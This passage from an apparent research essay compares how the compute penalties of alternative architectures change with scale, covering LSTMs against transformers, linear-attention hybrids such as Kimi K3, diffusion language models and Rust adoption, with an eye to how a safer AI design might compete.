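The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the fitted curves to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

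Refinements to the transformer since 2017 have mattered far less than its original design. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" version that undid four of these refinements, and the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. If that holds for larger models, the main obstacle for a new architecture is matching the original design.

By 2023, the improvements the study covers amount to a 3,360-fold saving in compute compared with an LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for about 72 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold saving counts twice as much as a tenfold one. That share may be too high, because the study counts only a twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, points this out and cites other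 estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold savings, which also grow with compute.

### Why the penalty depends on compute

The penalty grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. Let ℓ be the loss above its floor, and suppose that it falls as ℓ = A × C^(−a) for the better design and ℓ = B × C^(−b) for the worse one, where a is larger than b. If the better design uses compute C, the worse design needs a larger amount C′ that brings it to the same loss:

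B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

penalty = C′/C = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b − 1)

The factor (B/A)^(1/b) is a constant. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the penalty would be the same at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the penalty grows as C to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. Getting from a loss of 5.3 to 4.4 takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute, so the penalty should grow by a factor of 27 to the power 0.39, or 3.6, which is close to the measured increase from 7.9 to 29.

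Suppose, to use rounder numbers, that the incumbent's exponent is 0.10 and a safer design's is 0.08, so that a/b − 1 is 0.25. In a laboratory test where the incumbent uses 10¹⁸ operations, the safer design has a penalty of 2, which many people would gladly accept. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about the size of a large one in the mid-2020s, is 10⁸ times bigger. The penalty is then (10⁸)^0.25 = 100 times bigger, so the safer design needs 200 times the incumbent's compute.

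If we swap the exponents and assume a penalty of 10 when the safer design itself uses 10¹⁸ operations, the penalty falls to 1 at 10²² operations and to 0.1 at 10²⁶. At 10²⁶ operations, the safer design needs only a tenth of the incumbent's compute, so a laboratory that stopped after the small test would have abandoned the better design.

Researchers could have overlooked the transformer in a similar way. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which LSTMs and convolutional networks could be more efficient than transformers at small scales. Forethought argues that this mistake could not have lasted long, because by 2026 even a badly built transformer might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and anyone with enough compute would have noticed.

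The same growth puts any design with the worse exponent at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier compute has grown 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, an LSTM's penalty would rise by about 75 per cent a year even if nobody improved the transformer, and its developers would have to multiply their compute by about 7.3 every year to stay level.

### Was the transformer worth two years?

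Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller advantage. They collected test results for about 230 language models, 103 of them transformers, and fitted a statistical model to the results instead of training rival networks. In the best fit, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

They also converted the transformer's sevenfold saving into years of progress. They estimated that better algorithms had produced a roughly 20,000-fold saving in nine years. Since such savings multiply, the transformer's share is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20 per cent, which is nearly two of the nine years.

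The gap between 7.2 and 77 comes largely from Ho and colleagues' assumption that the transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every size. Under that assumption, the saving could hardly grow with compute, and it rose only from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. They warned that this neglected scale dependence. They also mention a more direct comparison from 2020, in which Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That is close to 77, though it includes three years of other improvements.

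Ho and colleagues found that compute needs halved about every eight months. At that rate, a factor of 77 would correspond to a little over four years of progress, but the rate is suspect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except to train larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, the usual method records a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms stayed the same after the switch. Measuring the transformer in years of average progress is therefore partly circular, because its own growing advantage helped to set the average. A penalty at a stated amount of compute is safer to apply to other designs.

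### How far to trust the figures

The figure of 77 is an extrapolation, and the claims about 2023 rest on much longer ones. The experiments reach roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about a billionth of a run at 10²⁶. The curves fit the measured points very closely, but that is little evidence that they stay straight so far beyond them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total saving by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The published figures have also changed. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives the total as 6,930, about twice the later figure, and Forethought quotes an earlier estimate of 91 for the penalty in 2017.

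The LSTM was also simple, with a single layer and no attention. A two-layer version did worse at every size tested, so the choice was reasonable for small networks. But GNMT had eight layers for reading and eight for writing, joined by attention, and a well-tuned network of that general kind still beat the original transformer in 2018. The study therefore probably overstates how far behind the best recurrent systems of 2017 were.

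Tuning could have distorted the result in the same direction. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might even change the exponents. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so attention's strength on long texts could have little effect on the result.

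All this gives little reason to expect a safer design to have the same exponent as a transformer. Its developers can check without much computing power by training the new design and a well-tuned transformer at several sizes. Unlike a single comparison, this would give an early estimate of whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017.

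## State-space and linear-attention models

Recurrent networks returned in the 2020s in forms that train almost as easily as transformers and cost much less to run on long texts. They have not replaced transformers, but developers have combined the new layers, called state-space and linear-attention layers, with some ordinary attention in hybrid models. In 2026, one of these hybrids came close to the frontier.

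### Why long texts are expensive

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, and a text 1,000 times longer takes a million times as many.

The keys and values also have to stay in memory, because any earlier token might matter later. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the technical blogger codepointer, gives the sizes for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026. With ordinary attention, each of the model's 93 layers would store 49,152 bytes per token, so a million-token text would take up 4.6 terabytes for a single user.

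### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. With q, k and v for the query, key and value, the output for token t is

Σ (q_t · k_i) v_i = q_tᵀ S_t, where S_t = Σ k_i v_iᵀ

and both sums run over all tokens i up to t. The matrix S_t does not depend on the query. The layer can therefore update it as each token arrives, S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ, and then throw the key and value away. Like an LSTM, it carries a memory of fixed size. In K3, each of these matrices has 128 rows and 128 columns, however long the text.

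In exchange, the layer loses exact recall. Suppose that keys have only two entries and values are single numbers. The layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1), so S is (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. A third token stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8) to S, making it (11, 15), and the query (1, 0) now returns 11 instead of 5. At most two keys with two entries can avoid overlapping, and the third key here overlaps with both of the others. In the same way, keys with 128 entries must start to overlap after 128 tokens, so the layer may garble a phone number or a line of code from far back in a document.

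Newer layers use the delta rule to limit the damage. Before storing a value, the layer looks up what the new key already returns, then stores only the difference between the two. In the example, the third key, (0.6, 0.8), already returns 8.6, so the layer adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and S becomes (5.84, 8.12). The third key now returns 10 and the first returns 5.84, which is much closer to 5. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the version in K3, also has gates that let each of the 128 rows fade at its own rate.

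Moonshot tested KDA on three artificial tasks, including reproducing a palindrome and recalling the value paired with one of many keys. KDA matched or beat a similar layer with only one rate of fading at every length up to 2,048 tokens. codepointer reports that Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens.

These layers also mostly avoid the LSTM's other problem, which is that it trains slowly because it processes one token at a time. KDA's gates depend only on the current token's input to the layer, not on the layer's previous output, so a chip can process a block of tokens as large matrix multiplications. Moonshot's code uses blocks of 16 tokens, which reduces a million sequential steps to 62,500.

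### From S4 to xLSTM

State-space models arrived at a similar design from control theory. Each layer updates a state x from its input u and reads its output y from the state:

x_t = A x_(t−1) + B u_t

y_t = C x_t

In S4, which Albert Gu and colleagues at Stanford published in late 2021, the matrices A, B and C are the same for every token. This makes training fast, because the whole calculation can be rewritten as one long convolution, but it also means the layer cannot store one word and skip the next depending on what they are. Gu and Tri Dao fixed this in Mamba, in December 2023, by computing B, C and the rate of forgetting from the current token. Their model of about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

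*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, October 2025) reported a much larger comparison between transformers and the xLSTM. The xLSTM is a modern LSTM that uses a matrix as its memory and can be trained in parallel. The team trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers on the same web text with the same recipe. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations.

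The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer across the whole range of compute, so its compute penalty was below 1. The old LSTM's penalty was already 7.9 in much smaller experiments and grew with scale. The xLSTM did better because it spends less compute on relating tokens to one another, so the same total compute can train a larger model. Given a prompt of 16,000 tokens, it also produced its first token in 30 to 50 per cent less time than a transformer of the same size.

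This is strong evidence about loss. The largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run, which is far closer to the frontier than the LSTM experiments came. The baseline was a dense transformer from 2023, which is less demanding than the mixture-of-experts designs that leading open models now use. Several of the researchers also work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. More seriously, Beck and colleagues measured only loss, which averages over all tokens. Few tokens depend on an exact detail from thousands of words earlier, so a model can have an excellent loss and still fail at tasks that depend on such details.

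### Keeping some attention

The usual remedy is to keep a few attention layers that can look up earlier tokens directly. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to the design of language models, finds the ratio of the two kinds of layer more informative than the word "hybrid". The counts below come from his guides and exclude layers that process each token separately.

| Model | Year | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
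|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | 36 | 12 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 20 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 2026 | 45 | 15 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 40 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 69 | 24 |

Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and Nemotron from the American chip maker Nvidia. Nemotron uses Mamba-2 for its recurrent layers, while the others use methods related to the delta rule. Ling 2.5, another Chinese model, goes further, with seven linear layers to each attention layer.

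K3, a hybrid model, saves memory in two ways. Each of its attention layers compresses the keys and values it stores to 1,152 bytes per token, about a 42nd of the usual amount, and 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention (KDA) instead. If all 93 layers used compressed attention, a text of a million tokens would need 107 gigabytes. With the KDA layers, it needs about 28, a further saving of nearly four times. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, however, codepointer calculates that the hybrid uses more memory than compressed attention alone would.

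### MiniMax goes back

In October 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax, which had worked on linear-attention hybrids, explained why its new 230-billion-parameter model, M2, used full attention again. Scholak (2025) reviewed the reasons in *Trouble in LA LA Land*. He had a stake in the question because his own team builds hybrids, but he thought MiniMax had made the right decision for its scale and schedule.

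One reason was quality. MiniMax's hybrids did well on the standard tests developers use to compare designs during pretraining, but a weakness appeared only at large scale, in long tasks that required multi-step reasoning or tool use. MiniMax had converted a trained full-attention model into a hybrid, and the conversion damaged the parts of the network that find and copy earlier text. The engineers tried to identify those parts and keep full attention there, but could not reliably find them all.

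The software was also immature. Scholak describes programs that would not build and serving systems that lacked standard features. One missing feature was prefix caching, which stores the results of processing a text's opening so that later requests can reuse them. Without it, linear attention loses much of its efficiency advantage in practice, because most commercial requests share long openings with earlier ones.

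Within days, Moonshot released Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. It matched or beat full attention on reasoning tests after the same fine-tuning. Scholak pointed out that M2 was about five times larger and that nobody knew whether the result would hold at that size.

Less than nine months later, Moonshot introduced K3, which Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as essentially Kimi Linear at about 58 times the size. So a very large hybrid can work, but whether it works better than full attention at that size remains unknown, since Moonshot has not released a full-attention K3 for comparison. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over its previous model, K2, but that figure also reflects other changes to the architecture, data and training.

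### How close the hybrids are to the frontier

In July 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

In October, Moonshot followed with K3.1 Pro, a version with further post-training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot also changed the 24 attention layers so that each selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a newer version of the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and that only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher than K3.1 Pro.

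The gap had widened again by 4 December, when K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On another index cited in the same article, K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days. A three-month lag is normal for open-weight models, so there is no sign that the architecture is holding Moonshot back.

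If parity means being no more than six months behind the frontier, hybrids of linear and standard attention reached it in July 2026, a little under five years after S4 and just over two and a half years after Mamba. Models with no attention at all have not reached it.

### Converting a trained model

It is cheaper to build a hybrid by converting a trained transformer, much as Goldstein and colleagues did to make recurrent models. *MiniCPM-SALA* (MiniCPM Team, 2026) describes converting a partly trained transformer, which had learned from 7 trillion tokens, into a hybrid with 9 billion parameters. A quarter of the hybrid's attention layers are sparse, meaning they attend to selected parts of the text, and the rest are linear.

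The engineers first used an algorithm to choose which layers to convert, excluding the first and last. They picked a type of linear attention that works much like the original attention, so that the new layers could reuse what the old ones had learned. They then froze the rest of the network and trained the linear layers on 1.3 billion tokens, in passages of 512 tokens.

After that, they trained the whole network on 1.3 trillion tokens in passages of about 4,000 tokens, then on another 216 billion in passages that lengthened to 520,000. Finally, they fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning, programming and conversation. The team's figure of 25 per cent compares the roughly 2 trillion tokens used in the whole process with the 8 trillion used to train the original transformer from scratch.

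That figure leaves out the 7 trillion tokens used to train the starting model. With those included, the hybrid took 9 trillion tokens, more than training from scratch. Conversion saves money only for someone who already has a trained transformer or can download one.

Converting an existing model shortens the time needed to catch up because the new model keeps most of the weights that store what the old one learned. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, the source of the conversion method, reports turning Qwen3 models into hybrids of comparable performance with 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of their pretraining data. The MiniCPM Team used over 800 times as many tokens, though much of that training taught the model to handle longer texts and to reason.

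The hybrid averaged 76.5 across ten standard tests, slightly above the 76.1 of the team's own MiniCPM-4.1. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge, it scored only 67.0 against MiniCPM-4.1's 72.7. On RULER, a test of long texts, it scored 89.4 at 128,000 tokens, far above Qwen3-8B's 71.7. But exact recall is still the weak point. On MRCR, which requires a model to pick out one of several similar passages in a long conversation, the hybrid was roughly level with Qwen3-8B and mostly well behind Ministral 3, a transformer of similar size.

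The best-known hybrids were trained from scratch rather than converted from an existing transformer. *MiniCPM-SALA* lists both Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear among the models trained this way. Conversion is more useful to a small group that wants to show what a new layer can do in a capable model, and a group working on a safer design is likely to be in that position. However, conversion only works for designs whose parts can replace a transformer's parts.

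### A wager on the transformer

In 2022, Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face that a transformer-like model would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush had written *The Annotated Transformer*, a popular guide, with working code, to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that at the time he had not expected the design to become so important across machine learning.

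About a year before the deadline, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Frankle's side a 98 per cent chance on a nearly identical question, which had opened in May 2024. Only 19 people had taken part, and they had not yet seen K3.

With less than four weeks to go, Frankle is almost certain to win the bet. The leading models are closed and their developers do not publish the architectures, but no developer has announced a leading model without attention. A model without attention released in December would have to lead on most benchmarks to change the outcome.

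The outcome would be harder to judge if K3.1 Pro were in the lead, because the proposition does not define "transformer-like". Nearly three-quarters of K3's layers use linear attention, so by a simple count it is mostly a recurrent network. Yet *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it a "mixture-of-experts transformer". Judged by overall layout, even the xLSTM, which has no attention, would be transformer-like, because it also alternates layers that relate tokens to one another with layers that process each token separately. So Rush could have been right that attention would lose most of its role and still have lost the bet.

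### What absorption would mean for a safer design

A useful component can spread quickly. Moonshot published KDA in October 2025, and by late 2026 a competing model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was using it. If a safer design included a layer that fitted into a transformer and made it cheaper to run, developers might adopt that layer within about a year, whatever they thought of the rest of the design.

Whether replacing only some of a model's attention layers brought any safety would depend on the kind of property. Memory use adds up over the layers, so replacing three-quarters of them saves nearly three-quarters of the memory on long texts. But a guarantee that memory use will never grow with the text requires every layer to meet it. K3 can't offer that guarantee because its 24 remaining attention layers use more memory as the text gets longer.

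Many safety properties are probably of the second kind. For example, someone might propose a purely recurrent model because it would be easier to audit. Everything such a model carries forward from a text is in its fixed-size memory, so an auditor could save a complete record of it at any moment. K3's KDA matrices contain about 108 million numbers, which is a lot to examine but does not increase with the length of the text. However, a record of K3's matrices would be incomplete because its attention layers can also go back to earlier tokens directly, so the audit would miss the details that the recurrent layers had failed to keep.

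Developers settled on roughly three linear layers to one attention layer because that mix gave good test scores at a low cost. They would probably choose the proportions of a partly safe hybrid the same way, and they could not tell from test scores and cost whether they had removed a layer that the safety argument depended on.

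## Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models can generate many tokens at once, whereas hybrids such as K3 still generate one at a time. They usually keep the transformer but change its training objective. Their developers mostly want speed and don't propose them as a way to make AI safer. But researchers have measured their compute penalty in at least five studies since 2023, which makes them an unusually good example of how that penalty changes as a design matures.

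### Refining a whole passage

If each word is one token, a standard (or autoregressive) model has to run the whole network five times to write "The dog ate my homework". A masked diffusion model starts with five blanks. In each run it predicts a word for every blank, keeps the words it is most confident about and leaves the rest blank for the next run. It might write "The dog ___ my ___" in the first run and fill in the two missing words in the second.

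But the model chooses all the words of a single run independently, so they may not fit together. "Ate my homework" and "chased my cat" are both plausible endings, so a model that fills both blanks at once may write "chased my homework". With a third run, it could settle on "ate" before choosing the last word. More runs generally give better text but take longer.

To train such a model, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a real text, from almost none to all of them, and train the network to restore them. The network can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

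Uniform diffusion starts from random words instead of blanks, so the model can change a word after writing it. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) illustrates this with a two-word passage that changes from "blue moon" to "dark cloud" and then to "red sunset". Continuous diffusion represents each word as a list of numbers and adds noise to the numbers, much as image generators do with pictures.

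### Five measurements of the penalty

All five studies used much the same method. The researchers set several compute budgets, trained models of different sizes at each budget and recorded the lowest loss for each. They then fitted a curve to these losses for each design and estimated the penalty from the gap between the curves.

*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) measured a penalty of about 64 for a continuous model. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found about 16 for masked diffusion. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, February 2026) compared three kinds of diffusion with a standard model, using five budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. It found a penalty of 14 for masked diffusion, 23 for a uniform model called Duo, and 32 for Eso-LM, a masked variant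 that can store and reuse keys and values as standard models do. Two more studies followed later that year.

| Date | Type of diffusion | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Continuous | 64 |
| October 2024 | Masked | 16 |
| February 2026 | Masked | 14 |
| February 2026 | Uniform (Duo) | 23 |
| February 2026 | Masked, with reusable keys and values (Eso-LM) | 32 |
| May 2026 | Continuous | 20 |
| October 2026 | Masked, usual scoring | 17.8 |
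| October 2026 | Masked, new scoring | 12.8 |
| October 2026 | Masked, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | Masked, in blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

These figures come from different methods and set-ups, so they don't form a single downward trend. The 2023 study used smaller budgets, different text and passages of 256 tokens, while the later ones used 2,048. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) modernised the 2023 model and found a penalty of 20 under Sahoo and colleagues' conditions. The fall from 64 therefore reflects both real progress and a change in how researchers measured the penalty. Even for plain masked diffusion, with similar text and budgets, the estimates range from 14 to 17.8.

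In Sahoo and colleagues' detailed results, a simpler training objective cut masked diffusion's compute multiplier from about 16 to about 14, so the masked model still needed about 14 times as much compute as the standard autoregressive (AR) model. Their introduction says that the objective reduces the multiplier "to within about 12% of AR", which sounds like near-parity, but the 12 per cent is the size of the improvement from 16 to 14.

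The October figures come from *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), for which Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models. They argue that the usual score is unfair to diffusion because it averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, whereas a model in use first fills in the words it predicts with the highest confidence. Scoring the same models in that order lowered the penalty from 17.8 to 12.8.

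The rest of the reduction came from changing the model. Many recent diffusion models finish one block of text before starting the next. With separate parts of the network for reading the finished text and filling in the current block, the penalty was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4. But a model with blocks of one token would be a standard model, so some of this gain comes from making the model more like a standard one. Small blocks also limit the model's speed, because it can write fewer tokens per run.

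In all five studies, the loss of the diffusion models fell about as fast with extra compute as that of the standard models. Their penalty was therefore nearly constant, unlike the LSTM's, which grew with scale. Wang and colleagues checked this with a compute budget three times their previous largest. Both designs did about 1 per cent worse than the fitted curves predicted, but the gap between them was almost exactly as expected. Extending the curves to a diffusion model trained with 10²⁶ operations would even reduce the penalty from 12.8 to about 5. However, such a run would be over 300,000 times larger than the biggest one they tested, and the researchers trust their exponents only within the range they measured.

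### Results on tasks

Sahoo and colleagues also trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens each. They tested the models on ARC-e, a set of easy school science questions where guessing scores about 25 per cent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before the mathematics test, they fine-tuned every model on 385,000 similar examples.

| Model | ARC-e, per cent | GSM8K, per cent |
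|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7 | 62.9 |
| Duo | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| Masked diffusion | 50.5 | 58.8 |
| Eso-LM | 46.0 | 33.4 |

On ARC-e, the best diffusion model was 19 points behind. Unfair scoring probably explains little of this gap, since Wang and colleagues' better scoring method raised average accuracy on similar tests by only about a point. Duo's lead on GSM8K is much less certain, because it amounts to about 38 of the 1,319 questions and could be due to chance. The researchers also made every model write one token at a time in this test, so Duo was no faster than the standard model.

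The gap also depends on the task when models can spend more compute on their answers. Khalil and Kundu, in *Task-Dependent Inference-Compute Scaling Frontiers*, compared existing models using the same amount of compute to generate text. On problems where the parts of an answer must jointly satisfy several constraints, the standard models levelled off at about 31 per cent, while the diffusion models reached 98.7 per cent. On GSM8K, the standard models were more than ten times as efficient.

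### When text is scarce

The penalties above assume that developers have as much fresh text as they want. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 standard ones on small collections of text, repeating each collection up to 800 times. On 100 million unique tokens, the best standard model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the text. With more passes, standard models began to memorise the text and did worse on new text. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

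This is probably because each repetition hides different words, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same text. When the researchers trained standard models to predict tokens in 16 different orders, the models' loss came close to that of the diffusion models. Developers who run short of text could therefore get much of this advantage without switching to diffusion. Standard models learn more from the same compute, however, and Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest this is partly because a model that always predicts the next token can specialise in that one task.

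Diffusion wins only if compute is plentiful relative to text. The researchers found that the compute C at which it draws level depends on the number of different tokens U:

log₁₀ U = 0.460 × log₁₀ C − 1.050

For 100 million tokens, C is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and it rises about 150-fold with each tenfold increase in text. If the formula held for 10 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large language model, the two designs would perform equally well at about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, roughly 30,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶-operation training run. That figure is very rough because the formula comes from experiments with at most 100 million different tokens, but it suggests that scarce text will not soon make diffusion the better choice for general models. Scarcity could matter sooner in fields such as robotics and healthcare, where there is less data.

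### How continuous diffusion stopped and restarted

Needing 64 times as much compute may have helped to halt research on continuous diffusion language models. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, writes that several groups published such models in 2022, including two that he worked on, but that after 2023 almost all new research used masks or random words instead. He suggests, in an explanation he calls "highly speculative", that ChatGPT turned researchers' attention from elegant theory to raw performance, and that few could take seriously a method that needed so much more compute.

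Gulrajani and Hashimoto described their model as a first attempt and expected further research to narrow the gap. But the revival began only in the second half of 2025, with models that mixed continuous and discrete methods. Purely continuous models returned in 2026. Dieleman thinks the main reason was a new way of compressing many refinement steps into a few. The method suits continuous models because they can adjust all the words together, whereas a masked model that fills in many blanks at once may choose words that don't match, such as "chased my homework".

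It is hard to say how much the pause delayed progress. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, continuous diffusion still had a higher penalty than masked diffusion (20 against 14), so researchers may have chosen the better method for the time. But they had little basis for that choice, because nobody had tested the two under the same conditions. A safer design with a poor first result could be delayed two years in the same way, even though retesting it would take few resources.

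### Customers who pay for speed

Diffusion models have paying users despite their training penalty, because they can write very quickly. A chip that serves one user spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. It must fetch them for every run of the network, whether the run produces one token or twenty, so producing several tokens per run saves time. The advantage is smaller when a chip serves many users at once, because they share each fetch.

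*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) introduced Google's open-weight diffusion model of the same name on 10 June 2026, promising text up to four times faster. The model has about 25 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion at a time. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that at each step the model keeps its high-confidence predictions and replaces the others with new random tokens. A block takes about 12 steps on average, and the model writes around 1,500 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

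Google's engineers avoided most of the training penalty by converting a finished standard model, Gemma 4, into DiffusionGemma, using less than 10 per cent of the tokens Gemma 4 was trained on. Google DeepMind acknowledges that DiffusionGemma performs worse than Gemma 4. So DiffusionGemma is good evidence that diffusion is fast, but it shows little about whether training a large diffusion model from scratch would be worthwhile.

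Inception sells its Mercury models for uses where speed matters. Mercury 2 went into search, voice and programming products, and Mercury 2.5 succeeded it on 8 September 2026. According to Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, the new model writes 1,107 tokens a second. One customer runs telephone agents that typically respond in about 170 milliseconds. Another, Augment Code, used Mercury to cut the wait for condensing long programming sessions from about 150 seconds to 27.

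Neither product is near the frontier in general ability. Inception compares Mercury 2.5 with cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not with the best models from the same companies. The first diffusion models for text appeared in 2021. About five years later, the approach has commercial users but does not broadly match the frontier.

Customers like these don't notice the training penalty. They care about speed, price and whether the model is good enough for a narrow job, and their payments can help fund larger models. Inception is already training its largest model yet. A safer design could enter the market in the same way if some buyers valued being able to check its reasoning more than broad ability. It would be harder to sell, though, because a telephone company can time Mercury's replies in an afternoon but can't test as quickly whether a model is less likely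 to act harmfully.

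## Memory-safe languages and verified software

Two newer approaches to ordinary software have been promoted mainly for their safety: the programming language Rust, which rules out a common class of security flaw, and verified programs, which come with a machine-checked proof that they meet their specification. Rust took ten years from its first stable version to overtake C++ in new code for Google's Android system. Verified programs stayed rare for much longer because proofs took years of expert labour, but AI has now sharply reduced that labour.

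### A memory error

In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, programmers decide when to reserve a block of memory and when to release it. This fragment of C gets it wrong:

```
char *a = malloc(16);      // reserve a block of 16 bytes
strcpy(a, "hello");        // store a greeting in it
char *b = a;               // b holds the same address as a
free(a);                   // release the block
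char *p = malloc(16);      // reserve a block for a password
strcpy(p, "secret");
puts(b);                   // print whatever is at b
```

The password will often be stored in the block the program has just released, so the last line prints "secret" instead of "hello". C compilers accept this code. Tests can easily miss the fault because it does harm only if something else has reused the block. Attackers look for such faults because they can sometimes use them to read secrets or take control of a program.

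Rust gives every value exactly one owner and releases the value's memory when that owner goes out of scope. If a programmer writes `let b = a;`, ownership of the greeting moves to `b`, and the compiler rejects any later use of `a`. The programmer can instead write `let b = &a;`, which lends the greeting to `b`. The compiler then checks that nothing releases or changes the greeting while `b` is still in use. At any time, a value can have either many readers or one writer. A Rust version of the faulty program would not compile, because it releases the greeting before the last use of `b`.

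These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow it down. Rust makes some other checks while the program is running, such as confirming that a list has at least ten items before the program reads the tenth.

Safe languages existed long before Rust, but most of them rely on a garbage collector, which searches memory for blocks that the program no longer needs. This takes extra memory and can pause the program at awkward moments. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes an operating-system kernel that was prototyped in one such language, Haskell, and then rewritten in C. Haskell's supporting software was much bigger than the kernel, and garbage collection was unsuitable for a system that had to respond on time. Java and similar languages took over much business software, but for these reasons operating systems stayed in C and C++.

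### From a side project to Android

Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, started Rust in 2006 as a personal project, and Mozilla later paid for its development.

| Year | Event | Years since version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Hoare starts Rust | – |
| 2015 | Version 1.0 | 0 |
| 2021 | Google adopts Rust for Android | 6 |
| 2022 | Linux accepts Rust code in its kernel | 7 |
| 2025 | New Rust overtakes new C++ in Google's Android code | 10 |

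The last date comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which compared the lines of Rust and C++ that Google's own developers added, minus those they deleted. Rust was slightly ahead in the first three quarters of 2025. Most of the old C++ remains, so the milestone applies only to new code.

The US National Security Agency recommended memory-safe languages in November 2022, and the White House urged software makers to adopt them in February 2024. Google had decided to switch Android to them before either statement, so the official advice could not have caused that decision, though it may have encouraged slower companies.

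### What Google measured

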